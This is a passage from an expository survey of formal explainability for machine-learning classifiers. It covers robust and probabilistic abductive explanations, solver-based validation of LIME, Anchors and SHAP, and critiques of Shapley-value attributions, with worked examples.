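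The neighbourhood also depends on the features' units. If a bank used Chebyshev distance with ε = 5 on its raw data, an applicant's age could change by up to five years but their income by only up to five dollars. Rescaling the features avoids this, but someone then has to decide how many dollars are equivalent to a year.

A small neighbourhood makes most sense for images, where it excludes almost all of the static that fills F. Chebyshev distance lets every pixel change slightly, so it suits questions about noise and deliberate tampering, but it is less suitable for ordinary variation. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the left turns some white pixels black, which puts the image far outside the neighbourhood even though a person would hardly notice the change.

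Nearby inputs can also be impossible. Under Hamming distance, an input describing a never-married husband is one change away from an input describing a married husband. Izza and colleagues define adversarial examples under an extra constraint that could exclude such impossible inputs.

The main drawback for someone like Clive is that the explanation may not apply to the people he compares himself with. "Age and income" could be sufficient for everyone within ε of him, while Bessie, who has the same age and income but differs greatly in other ways, lies outside the neighbourhood and gets her loan.

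### Letting the chosen features vary

Distance-restricted explanations limit how much the other features can change, but they still fix the chosen ones at exact values. *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples*, an anonymous conference submission, does the reverse. In a δ-robust abductive explanation, each chosen feature can vary within an interval and the others can take any value:

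for every x in F: if vᵢ − δᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ vᵢ + δᵢ for each feature i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

Here δᵢ is half the width of an interval, not a probability. Setting every δᵢ to zero gives an ordinary abductive explanation, so the guarantee over intervals is stronger than a proof about exact values over F. The paper's motivation is measurement error, such as a blood pressure of 140.0 that could as easily have been read as 140.1.

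The user first chooses an interval for each feature. The algorithm checks that the prediction holds when all the features vary within their intervals, and reports failure if it doesn't. If the prediction holds, the algorithm tries to free each feature completely, as in ordinary deletion. The remaining features are also sufficient when fixed at the instance's exact values, but the set may not be minimal in that case, because some features may be necessary only when the others can vary within their intervals.

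The inflated explanations described earlier also use intervals, but each interval is widened in turn for as long as the proof holds, so features late in the order may have little or no room to vary. In the paper's example, which classifies glass by its chemical composition, the inflated explanation fixes the potassium content at a single value. With features scaled from 0 to 1 and δ set to 0.09, the δ-robust explanation lets every chosen feature vary by the same amount. It covers only 43% of the area of the inflated one, but computing it takes far fewer queries to the reasoner.

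The paper extends the idea to groups of inputs with the same prediction, such as patients with similar records. It explains the group's average member, with intervals proportional to each feature's standard deviation within the group. But the guarantee may not cover every member of the group. One example explains three handwritten digits together, using intervals that extend 0.3 standard deviations either side of the average. If a pixel differs among the three images, at least one image must lie further from the average than that. If the explanation includes such a pixel, the guarantee therefore excludes at least one of the three images.

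### Replacing certainty with probability

Like an anchor, a probabilistic explanation can be shorter because it allows rare exceptions. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) imagine a case where it takes six facts to guarantee a loan approval, but two of them might correctly predict approval for 98% of the applicants who match them. They defend the shorter explanation by citing psychological research that suggests people can process only about four or five interacting variables at once.

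Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, define a δ-relevant set for classifiers with yes/no features. A set S qualifies if

P(κ(x) = κ(v), given that xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in S) ≥ δ,

where x is equally likely to be any input in F. Here δ is a probability again.

When δ is below 1, adding a feature can make an explanation worse. Suppose a classifier with two yes/no features predicts 0 only for the input (1, 0), and the instance to explain is (1, 1).

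| Features fixed | Matching inputs | Of these, predicted 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| x₁ | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| x₂ | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Fixing x₁ = 1 removes two inputs that have the right prediction and keeps the exception, so the probability falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

This is why a single deletion pass can keep unnecessary features, as it did for the admissions classifier. Here, with a threshold of 0.7, a pass that tries to delete x₂ first returns {x₂}, although the empty set also meets the threshold. A second pass would remove x₂.

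Even repeated passes may not find a subset-minimal set. For example, a classifier might have two features with three possible values each, and predict 1 when both are zero or neither is. For the instance (0, 0), the probability that the prediction stays the same is 1 if both features are fixed, 1/3 if only one is, and 5/9 if neither is. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm can't drop either feature alone, although dropping both would meet the threshold. The set of both features is locally minimal, meaning that no single feature can be removed, but not subset-minimal, because a smaller subset, the empty set, also qualifies.

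This difference may seldom matter in practice. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, found in experiments that locally minimal sets were usually also subset-minimal. They worked with classifiers whose probabilities are practical to compute, including decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers like the one in the admissions example. For a decision tree, a program can calculate the probability exactly by counting the matching inputs that reach each leaf.

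### Why the weaker claim is harder to check

For classifiers in general, allowing exceptions makes an explanation harder to verify. One counterexample is no longer enough to refute an explanation, so the reasoner has to determine what share of the matching inputs are exceptions, and there may be too many inputs to count.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether some set of at most k features is δ-relevant is NP^PP-complete for 0.5 ≤ δ < 1. The NP part comes from the number of candidate sets, and the PP part from the counting needed to check each one. They consider such problems generally out of reach for conventional computing.

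Relaxing the threshold solves the counting problem, but finding a short explanation remains hard. Random sampling can reliably distinguish sets with a probability of at least δ from sets with a probability of at most δ − γ, for some gap γ, if either answer is acceptable in between. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest possible size, where d is the number of features and α is any constant above zero. With 100 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 63. This is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out good performance on particular models.

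*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) uses an approximate counter, a program that estimates how many inputs satisfy a logical formula, with a proven error bound. The paper's deletion algorithm calls the counter each time it tries to drop a feature. For a threshold T, the final explanation has a probability of at least T − ε, and this guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm achieves this by limiting the failure probability of each of its m calls to δ/m.

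### Probabilistic guarantees for linear explanations

Koriche and his co-authors extend the probabilistic approach to linear explanations, which can also show the direction and size of each feature's effect. In one of their examples, a customer's interest rate is 8%. A low debt ratio lowers the rate by 3 percentage points and a short credit history raises it by 11. An explanation that only selected features would list both without showing that they have opposite effects.

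Their explanation is a list of weights w, at most k of which are nonzero. It must reproduce the model's output for the instance exactly, a condition they call anchoring (unrelated to the Anchors tool). They measure two kinds of error. Relevance error measures how far the model's outputs for inputs with the same weighted sum as the instance differ from its output for the instance. For a classifier, it is the share of those inputs that get a different prediction from the instance. Fidelity error measures how well the weighted sum predicts the model's output across the whole neighbourhood.

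Relevance is closer to what a reader wants to know, but it is hard to compute. Finding the linear explanation with the lowest relevance error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. Fidelity is easy to estimate from samples, so Koriche and colleagues minimise that instead and prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error.

The number σ sets how closely the distribution clusters around the instance. Each yes/no feature keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), independently of the others. At σ = 0, all inputs are equally likely, and at σ = 1 about 27% of the features change.

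The proof starts from the fact that the explanation reproduces the model's output for the instance, so it gives that same output for every input with the same weighted sum. The two errors are equal on those inputs. An input has the same weighted sum if it agrees with the instance on all the features with nonzero weights, which happens with probability at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k). Inputs with the same weighted sum therefore make up at least that share of the distribution, so their average error is at most the overall average error divided by that share.

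In experiments on 16 data sets, with five weights and σ = 1, Koriche and colleagues' exact method had a lower relevance error than LIME on 15 and tied on the other. On a credit approval data set, the error was 0.007 for the exact method and 0.043 for LIME. LIME failed to reproduce the model's output at the instance in all 160 tasks. However, LIME often had the lower fidelity error, so an explanation can fit the neighbourhood well on average and still be unreliable for the inputs that match it.

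The proven bound is much weaker than these measurements. On the *Adult* census data, the fidelity error was 0.152 and the multiplier is 4.79, so the bound allows a relevance error of 0.73, whereas the measured error was 0.094. On the *Nomao* data set, the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore does not establish the method's advantage over LIME at these settings, and the evidence for it is experimental. The bound is tighter for smaller neighbourhoods, with a multiplier of 1.9 at σ = 2 and 1.3 at σ = 3, but it then covers mostly inputs that are nearly identical to the instance.

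### How this differs from an anchor

An anchor with 95% precision and a 0.95-relevant set satisfy the same formula, but methods differ in how they obtain the probability. For a decision tree, a program can calculate it exactly under a stated distribution. An approximate counter gives a proven bound on it, while the Anchors method only estimates it from samples.

Koriche and colleagues write that Anchors combines probabilistic and model-agnostic explanation "but only heuristically". They object that Anchors gives no guarantee about the length of its rules or the approximation quality of its search. The objection about length is less damaging than it sounds, because Wäldchen and colleagues' result means that no polynomial-time method can give a useful guarantee about length for classifiers in general.

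Sampling can also be rigorous. For a rule chosen in advance, about 26,500 independent draws from a stated distribution are enough to estimate the rule's precision to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, whatever the model. An approximate counter gives the same kind of guarantee, but it works from a logical description of the model, so it can handle exceptions too rare to show up in a random sample.

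Calculating a probability exactly doesn't help if the distribution is unsuitable. Wäldchen and colleagues treat all inputs as equally likely, but in the head injury data discussed earlier, only about one combination in 13,000 describes a possible patient. An explanation could therefore hold for 99.9% of the combinations that match it and still fail for every real patient who matches it, except the one it was meant to explain. Anchors copies values from real records, so its rough estimate may be more informative about real patients than an exact figure for a uniform distribution.

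### Whether "rigorous" still applies

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues reserved "rigorous" for explanations that hold on the entire instance space. Of these explanations, only the δ-robust ones meet that standard. Later work from the same research community uses the word more loosely. Marques-Silva and colleagues use it in the title of their paper on samples, and Izza and colleagues call distance-restricted explanations "rigorous provided the distance to a given input is small enough".

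The defence of the looser usage is that the guarantee is explicit and proved. A sample-based explanation has no exceptions in the sample, whereas LIME doesn't guarantee this even for the copies it tests. Cooper and Amgoud, who proposed sample-based explanations, more cautiously describe them as approximations and warn that they are "only valid for the instances in the dataset".

Probabilistic explanations are the hardest to reconcile with the original argument for rigour. In their 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues criticise model-agnostic explainers for allowing cases like Bessie and Clive's, but their own probabilistic explanations also allow them at any threshold below 1. If 5% of the applicants who match Clive's explanation can be approved, Bessie may be one of them. Izza and colleagues acknowledge that they are giving up "(absolute) rigor" in exchange for shorter explanations. They keep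 a calculated limit on how common cases like Bessie's can be, but this is useful to Clive only if the bank tells him the limit and the distribution it assumes.

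## How often approximate explanations fail, and on which inputs

Both sides have reason to object when a heuristic explanation fails on an input that describes another customer, but only those who want explanations to cover all of F will mind if it fails on an impossible input, such as a never-married husband. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the explanations fail on, and the most widely cited rates don't include that information.

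### The 2019 validation study

Those rates come from a 2019 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues, the first to check LIME and Anchors against proofs. They used *adult*, *lending* and *recidivism*, which the Anchors paper had also used, along with *compas* and *german*, a set of German credit records. For each data set, they trained boosted trees with XGBoost on 80% of the records, using 50 trees per class, each at most three questions deep. They then ran both explainers on every distinct record.

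Checking an explanation took one call to an SMT solver. If the solver found a counterexample, the explanation was optimistic. If it proved there was none, the program tried to remove features from the explanation. If any could be removed, the explanation was pessimistic. The solver's constraints gave each feature exactly one value, so no counterexample belonged to two age groups. They did not otherwise restrict which values could occur together.

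The table gives the share of explanations that were optimistic. The SHAP figures come from Ignatiev (2020), in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*.

| Data set | Distinct records | Anchors | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *adult* | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 70.7% |
| *lending* | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |
| *recidivism* | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 85.9% |
| *compas* | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 60.4% |
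| *german* | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 63.0% |

At most 1.7% of anchors on any data set were pessimistic, but 37% of SHAP's explanations on *german* were. The other 63% were optimistic, so none of SHAP's explanations on that data set was both correct and minimal.

LIME did better than Anchors on four of the five data sets, but the comparison favoured LIME. Its user must set the number of features to report, and the study set it to the length of a proven explanation for the same record. Anchors determines the length of its own rules, which were usually shorter, and a shorter rule matches more inputs, so it has more chances to fail. The study also treated LIME's highest-scoring features as sufficient for the prediction, which its developers never claimed.

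### Why the loan data are an exception

Ignatiev and colleagues were surprised that only 3% of anchors failed on *lending*. The failure rate is probably low because those predictions are simple. Ribeiro and colleagues trained their own boosted trees on the same data and found that a low enough credit score was sufficient for a prediction of "bad loan", and that loan size mattered only for scores in the middle of the range. When one feature determines the prediction, an explainer that identifies that feature has found an abductive explanation, even if it cannot prove that the explanation holds on every input.

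The lengths of the explanations support this. On *lending*, proven explanations averaged 1.4 features and anchors averaged 1.3. On *german*, even the shortest proven explanations averaged 6.3 features, while anchors averaged 2.2. An anchor with fewer features than the shortest sufficient set can't be sufficient, so most anchors on *german* were bound to fail. The failure rate for Anchors therefore depends more on how many features a model's predictions involve than on how well Anchors chose its two or three features.

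### A pit viper and a toad

One example in the 2019 paper has a counterexample that undoubtedly exists. The Zoo data set describes animals by features such as fins, feathers and number of legs, and the task is to predict each animal's class. The paper uses a boosted-tree model with one tree per class, and each tree tests one feature. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

| Class | Question | Pit viper | Toad |
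|---|---|---|---|
| Reptile | Is it venomous? | Yes: **0.029** | No: −0.044 |
| Amphibian | Does it have a tail? | Yes: −0.055 | No: **0.008** |
| Mammal | Does it give milk? | No: −0.054 | No: −0.054 |
| Bird | Does it have feathers? | No: −0.055 | No: −0.055 |
| Fish | Does it have fins? | No: −0.055 | No: −0.055 |
| Invertebrate | Does it have a backbone? | Yes: −0.055 | Yes: −0.055 |
| Bug | Does it have six legs? | No: −0.055 | No: −0.055 |

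For the pit viper, Anchors returned a rule with four conditions: no hair, no milk, no fins, and a condition on teeth, which the paper gives as "toothed" in one place and "not toothed" in another. The toad is also in the data set and matches the pit viper on all four features, so it meets the rule either way, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. Ignatiev writes that there were many similar examples.

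The scores show that the anchor failed because it mentions neither venom nor tails, on which the viper and the toad differ. Two of its four conditions, hair and teeth, concern features that the model doesn't use. A proof has to fix six features: milk, feathers, fins, legs, backbone, and either the tail or the venom. Ignatiev and colleagues obtained the version with the tail by repairing the anchor. They used the deletion algorithm but tried to drop the features outside the anchor first, so that more of the anchor was likely to survive. The repair kept milk and fins and discarded hair and teeth.

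The anchor leaves five of the model's seven yes-or-no questions unanswered, so 32 combinations of answers are possible. The model predicts a reptile for only three of them. Many of the other 29, such as feathers with six legs and no backbone, match no animal. An explainer could reasonably ignore those combinations, but not the toad, which is a real animal.

### What the 99.7% counts

The highest figure in the 2019 study, 99.7%, means that 997 of the 1,000 anchors on *german* had at least one counterexample in F. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give the same figure in their account of Bessie and Clive as the highest frequency of comparable cases, although the study did not look for pairs of real customers.

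The data set has 21 features, so an anchor with two conditions leaves 19 open. Even if each of those had only two possible values, 524,288 inputs would match the anchor. A single exception among them puts the anchor in the 99.7% that have exceptions, even if no real person matches that input. An anchor with half a million exceptions counts the same, because the solver stops at the first one it finds. A conflict like Bessie and Clive's is much more specific, because it requires two real people who match the same rule and receive opposite decisions.

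In 2020, Ignatiev stated that these negative results assume explanations must be "meaningful over the entire feature space". He added that if some of the space is irrelevant, rigorous explainers can also account for this. The results also assume that an anchor must hold without exception, whereas the Anchors method is meant to provide only 95% precision.

### Counting the exceptions

A second study from the same research group measured how common the exceptions were. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) trained binarized neural networks on *adult*, *lending* and *recidivism* and translated each network into a logical formula. For 300 randomly chosen records from each data set, they used an approximate counter to estimate the share of inputs matching the anchor that received the same prediction as the record.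 Anchors had estimated its own precision at about 0.99 on average. Over all of F, the counted averages were 0.67 for *adult*, 0.87 for *lending* and 0.75 for *recidivism*. When they restricted the count to a neighbourhood of the record, in which at most half of the remaining features could change, the averages rose to 0.81, 0.92 and 0.80.

The counter's formal guarantee is too loose to establish these gaps. At the settings used, each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with probability at least 80%. Precision is a ratio of two counts, so it could be off by a factor of more than three even if both counts are within that bound. But tests of the counter have found typical errors of around 4%, so the evidence is stronger than the guarantee alone would suggest. Drawing random inputs that match each anchor would also be an easy way to check the counts over all of F.

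Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchors' precision estimates are "unrealistically high" on several data sets. But their count and Anchors measure precision over different distributions. The count gives every combination of values equal weight, while Anchors copies the values outside the rule from real records. Anchors' estimate of 0.99 for *adult* and the count's 0.67 could therefore both be correct. The paper treats every combination of features in its census example as plausible, even a husband who has never married, and the neighbourhoods don't exclude such combinations either.

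The Anchors paper reports a third measure, the precision of anchors on real records that neither the model nor the explainer had seen. The table shows all three measures, with precision converted to the share of exceptions.

| Measure | *adult* | *lending* | *recidivism* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors with a counterexample anywhere in F | 80.5% | 3.0% | 99.4% |
| Matching inputs in F with a different prediction | 33% | 13% | 25% |
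| Matching unseen records with a different prediction | 3.8% | 0.7% | 5.2% |

The comparison is rough because the middle row is for neural networks and the other two are for separately trained boosted trees. (With the same models, *lending* could not have exceptions to only 3% of its anchors and still average 13% in the row below.) Even so, the differences are large. On *recidivism*, almost every anchor has an exception somewhere, and a quarter of the matching combinations are exceptions, but only about one in 20 matching people is. Most of the counterexamples in F must therefore be combinations that are rare or absent among real people.

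### How many failures involve impossible inputs

Yu and colleagues tested this more directly, using the rules they had mined from training data. They checked explanations from all three heuristic tools twice, first over F and then only over inputs that satisfy the rules. The table shows the average percentage of correct explanations in each check.

| Explainer | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
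|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 24.0 → 73.9 | 13.9 → 73.0 | 6.6 → 70.1 |
| LIME | 6.1 → 31.1 | 38.3 → 60.6 | 8.2 → 47.9 |
| SHAP | 49.5 → 91.7 | 72.9 → 93.8 | 58.9 → 95.0 |

About two thirds of Anchors' failures disappeared for each type of model, because every counterexample to those anchors broke at least one of the mined rules. If the rules are accurate, most of the failures that a study like the 2019 one would report for Anchors could not occur on real inputs.

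SHAP's impressive results may partly reflect the length of its explanations. Yu and colleagues included every feature whose score favoured the prediction, whereas the 2019 study limited the number of features for LIME. A set that contains most of the features is likely to be sufficient, and the great majority of the correct explanations from all three tools contained features they didn't need.

With the rules in place, 27% of anchors for boosted trees still had a counterexample, as did 39% of LIME's explanations and 6% of SHAP's. These figures could be too high, because an input can satisfy every mined rule and still be impossible. They could also be too low, because the mined rules exclude some real people, who might have been counterexamples. If the person whose prediction is being explained breaks a rule, an explanation can count as correct only because no permitted input matches it. This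 is most likely with long explanations such as SHAP's.

### Later tests

In *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, a separate research group (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022) found a similar failure rate for Anchors on the census data, with about 87% of its rules having exceptions in the full feature space. They also tested MinSetCover, which guarantees that its rules have no exceptions among the records in a database. On the same data, 97.4% of MinSetCover's rules had exceptions in the full feature space.

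A rule can therefore be correct for every person in the database and still be almost certain to fail the 2019 test. This weakens the case for treating failure on F as evidence that an explanation misleads real customers. But a rule with no exceptions in the database may still be wrong about the next applicant who matches it.

Almost all images in F are random noise, which is the obvious objection to using the 2019 method on images. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) avoids this problem by considering only images within a fixed distance of the original. It tests neural networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and reports results for Anchors and for SIS, another heuristic method that looks for a sufficient part of the input. Each figure is the percentage of 100 images for which the explanation was provably sufficient.

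| Explainer | Digits | Photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS | 22% | 0% | 6% |

Every counterexample is close to a real image, so impossible combinations far from the original can't account for these failures. The test changes individual pixels slightly, though, while Anchors' image explanations were designed to describe what happens when another picture covers part of the scene. The results matter to anyone worried about deliberate tampering, but they don't show how often an anchor for one photograph of a dog would fail on another photograph.

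Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva give the most direct evidence about real records in *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2026). They trained random forests on 35 data sets, explained ten predictions from each, and compared every explanation with up to 10,000 rows of the training data. After they excluded cases in which a tool ran out of time or memory, 322 predictions remained. For 256 of these (about 80%), at least one real row matched the anchor but belonged to a different class. Yet the anchors' average precision on the same rows was 0.97.

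These two results are compatible because a rule that matches many people has many chances to fail. If each matching person has an independent 3% chance of being an exception, a rule that matches 100 people will have at least one exception 95% of the time. A bank with enough customers could find a counterexample to almost any anchor, even if the anchors were right about nearly everyone. The share of explanations with at least one real counterexample therefore depends partly on the size of the database, so the share of matching people who are exceptions is more informative.

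For Clive, this means that at least one person who matches his explanation has probably had a loan approved, although most people who match it have not. It doesn't mean that the bank gave the same explanation for both decisions.

### A test that could settle the factual dispute

Training rows are not ideal for measuring failures, because a random forest can memorise unusual cases. A better study would collect explanations from a model in use and check them against later applicants. For each explanation, it would report how many applicants matched it and how many of those received a different decision.

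The average error rate alone would not show how the errors are spread across explanations. A 3% average could mean that every explanation is wrong for 3% of the people who match it, or that one explanation in ten is wrong for 30% of them and the rest are never wrong. The second case would be much worse for the people who received the faulty explanations, especially if they mostly belonged to one group.

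The study would also need a lot of data, because some anchors match very few people. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments on *recidivism*, the average anchor for a neural network matched 1.1% of the test records. At that rate, about 11 out of 1,000 new people would match. If none of the 11 were an exception, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 matching people with no exceptions, which would require about 27,000 records.

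When the solver finds a counterexample but no real person has yet matched one, records can't show whether such a person could exist. In those cases, the researchers could use the solver to generate many counterexamples, mix a random sample of them with real applications, and show them all to loan officers without saying where each came from. If the officers judged nearly all of the counterexamples impossible, there would be little reason to lengthen explanations to exclude them. If they thought many described people who might apply next year, the bank would need to warn Clive that his explanation may not hold for such people.

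## Whether SHAP scores mislead about which features matter

The studies of failure rates turned SHAP's scores into sets of features and tested whether those sets were sufficient, which SHAP is not designed to guarantee. Since *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), some of the same researchers have criticized the scores more directly, arguing that even when calculated exactly, they can rank a feature that makes no difference to a prediction above the one that determines it.

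### How SHAP divides a prediction

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. A characteristic function, w, gives the amount that each set of players could earn together. With m players, the Shapley value of player i is

score(i) = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words, the players arrive in a random order, and each one's score is the average amount by which their arrival raises w. The scores always add up to the difference between w for all the players and w for none, and a player who never changes w gets zero.

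In SHAP, the players are the features, and w is an expected output:

w(S) = the expected value of κ(x), given that xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in S.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with certain attractive properties, but the proof takes the characteristic function w as given. A different characteristic function produces different scores with the same properties.

### A deciding feature that scores zero

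Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model with two binary features to illustrate the problem. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is −0.5 when x₂ = 0 and 1.5 when x₂ = 1. The instance is (1, 1), so the output is 1.

Here x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of the other feature, x₂, and {x₁} is the only abductive explanation. Feature x₂ is therefore irrelevant in the technical sense that it appears in no abductive explanation.

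If all four inputs are equally likely, the expected output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x₁ is known, 1.25 when only x₂ is known, and 1 when both are. The scores follow from the two possible orders:

| Order in which the features become known | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | +0.25 | 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | 0 | 0.25 |

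The feature that settles the output scores zero because its two contributions cancel out. All the credit goes to the irrelevant feature, and it comes entirely from inputs where x₁ = 0, unlike the instance being explained. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, identify this as the general weakness, since anyone designing a model can change the SHAP scores almost at will by setting the model's outputs in regions that have no bearing on the prediction.

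### How far the example depends on the distribution

The zero depends on the assumption that all four inputs are equally likely. Suppose instead that the features are independent, with x₁ = 1 with probability p and x₂ = 1 with probability q. The scores become

score(x₁) = (1 − p)(1 − 2q) / 2 and score(x₂) = (1 − p)(1 − q).

x₁ scores zero only if q is exactly 1/2 or if p = 1, in which case the output never varies. The irrelevant feature's positive score is much more robust, since it occurs whenever p and q are both below 1. The table gives the scores for p = 1/2.

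| q | Average output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 1.15 | −0.20 | 0.05 |

Changing p rescales both scores, so it never changes their order. If a user ranks features by absolute score, the irrelevant one comes first whenever q is below 3/4. The misleading ranking is therefore much more stable than the zero score.

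Adjusting the distribution doesn't fully answer the criticism, because a critic can adjust the model too. At q = 0.9, for example, changing the two outputs for x₁ = 0 to −0.9 and 1.1 brings the score of x₁ back to zero. An exact zero is a coincidence in any particular model, but for every choice of p and q below 1, some model produces one.

### Continuous models and published ones

Létoffé and colleagues extend the example to real-valued features, first with a function that jumps between values and then with one that is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. In both, the output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1, yet x₁ still scores zero at (1, 1), so the zero score does not depend on sudden jumps in the output. The score of x₂ is 0.5 in the version with jumps. In the continuous version it works out at 0.25 for the parameter value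 they choose, although the paper repeats the figure of 0.5.

In the continuous version, x₂ is irrelevant only if x₁ is exactly 1. At x₁ = 0.9, raising x₂ from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2. Someone who had measured x₁ with an error of 0.1 would have good reason to care about x₂, and for them the SHAP score is arguably less misleading than calling x₂ irrelevant.

These models were all built to demonstrate the problem, but Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, also examined two decision trees from earlier publications. They calculated exact SHAP scores, treating all inputs as equally likely, and counted the inputs for which some irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than some relevant one. This happened for 151 of the 768 possible inputs (19.7%) to a tree for medical diagnosis and 82 of the 486 (about 17%) to a tree that judges whether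 fruit is ripe. For decision diagrams built from five public data sets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

So misordered scores are fairly common in these models, at least under a uniform distribution. A relevant feature with a score of exactly zero is much rarer. Huang and Marques-Silva report one for only two inputs to the diagnosis tree.

For one patient in the diagnosis tree, an irrelevant feature has a larger SHAP score, in absolute value, than two relevant ones. The abductive explanations are {age, vomiting} and {age, zone}, where "zone" records whether the patient lives in a rural, peri-urban or urban area. Vomiting and zone each score 0.045, while the irrelevant feature, the absence of petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin), scores −0.143. The score is negative because the tree makes this same prediction for every patient who has petechiae, so their absence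 counts against the prediction on average. A doctor might well want to know that, but would be wrong to conclude that this patient's result depended on petechiae, because the tree makes the same prediction for this patient with or without them.

### Scoring features by sufficiency

Létoffé and colleagues blame the characteristic function for these problems and want to keep Shapley's formula. Their replacement, which they first set out in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), is

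w(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient set, and 0 otherwise.

A feature's corrected score is the share of orders in which fixing that feature turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. In the two-feature model, x₁ does this in both orders and x₂ in neither, so their scores are 1 and 0. A feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The method also works for classes that aren't numbers, and renumbering the classes can't change the scores.

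The idea comes from the study of voting, where Shapley and Martin Shubik in 1954 measured a voter's power by how often that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) show that several other scores based on abductive explanations correspond to known measures of voting power.

The two kinds of score can rank features in the same order. For the university applicant with four yeses, the corrected scores are 1/3 each for work experience and the GPA, and 1/6 each for the first application and the exam. If admission counts as 1, rejection as 0 and all 16 combinations are equally likely, the SHAP scores are about 0.20 each for work experience and the GPA, and 0.11 each for the other two.

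Corrected scores can mislead in a different way, because they ignore how common exceptions are. Suppose a bank approves everyone with a high income except people in one postcode out of 10,000. For an approved applicant, both income and postcode are necessary, so each has a corrected score of 1/2. If half the applicants have high incomes and all postcodes are equally likely, SHAP gives income almost 0.5 and postcode less than 0.0001. Most people who asked what mattered to the bank would find SHAP's scores more helpful. Corrected scores are also never negative, so they can't show that the absence of petechiae counted against a diagnosis.

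The tool nuSHAP estimates corrected scores by drawing random orders of the features, adding the features one at a time, and recording which one makes the set sufficient. Its published tests used enough orders to keep the sampling error in a score within 0.0015 with a probability of at least 98.5%.

Checking sufficiency over F for every set would take too long on complex models, so nuSHAP checks it on a sample of inputs instead. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers. Any score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features is therefore hard to compute in general.

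Using a sample of inputs weakens the guarantee that irrelevant features score zero. If the sample for the two-feature model lacks the input (0, 1), then every sampled input with x₂ = 1 has output 1, and {x₂} looks sufficient. Both features would then get a corrected score of 1/2, although x₂ is irrelevant over F. The bound on sampling error doesn't rule this out, because it covers the random choice of orders, not the choice of inputs.

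### How different the rankings are

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular data sets and MNIST, giving nuSHAP the same samples SHAP had drawn. They explained 50 predictions from each tabular data set and 20 from MNIST. They compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap, which is near 1 when two lists have the same features at the top in the same order, and 0 when they share none. They counted only the top five features and gave most weight to the first three.

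They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools. The last column of the table, which is not in their paper, gives the average overlap between two random orderings at the same settings.

| Data set | Features | Mean overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *iris* | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| *mux6* | 6 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| *corral* | 6 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| *spambase* | 57 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
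| *adult* | 14 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| *connect-4* | 42 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| *spectf* | 44 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| *dna* | 180 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| *clean1* | 166 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| *coil2000* | 85 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The summary fits MNIST but not the rest of the table. On *iris*, the highest possible overlap is 0.94, so a mean of 0.84 is strong agreement. On the *adult* census data, the overlap is well short of agreement but nearly three times the level expected by chance. The overlap is above chance on all ten tabular data sets. The paper ranks SHAP's scores both with their signs and by absolute size, which gives two sets of means. These are mostly close, but on *dna* they are 0.17 and 0.43, so part of the disagreement there depends on how the user interprets SHAP's negative scores.

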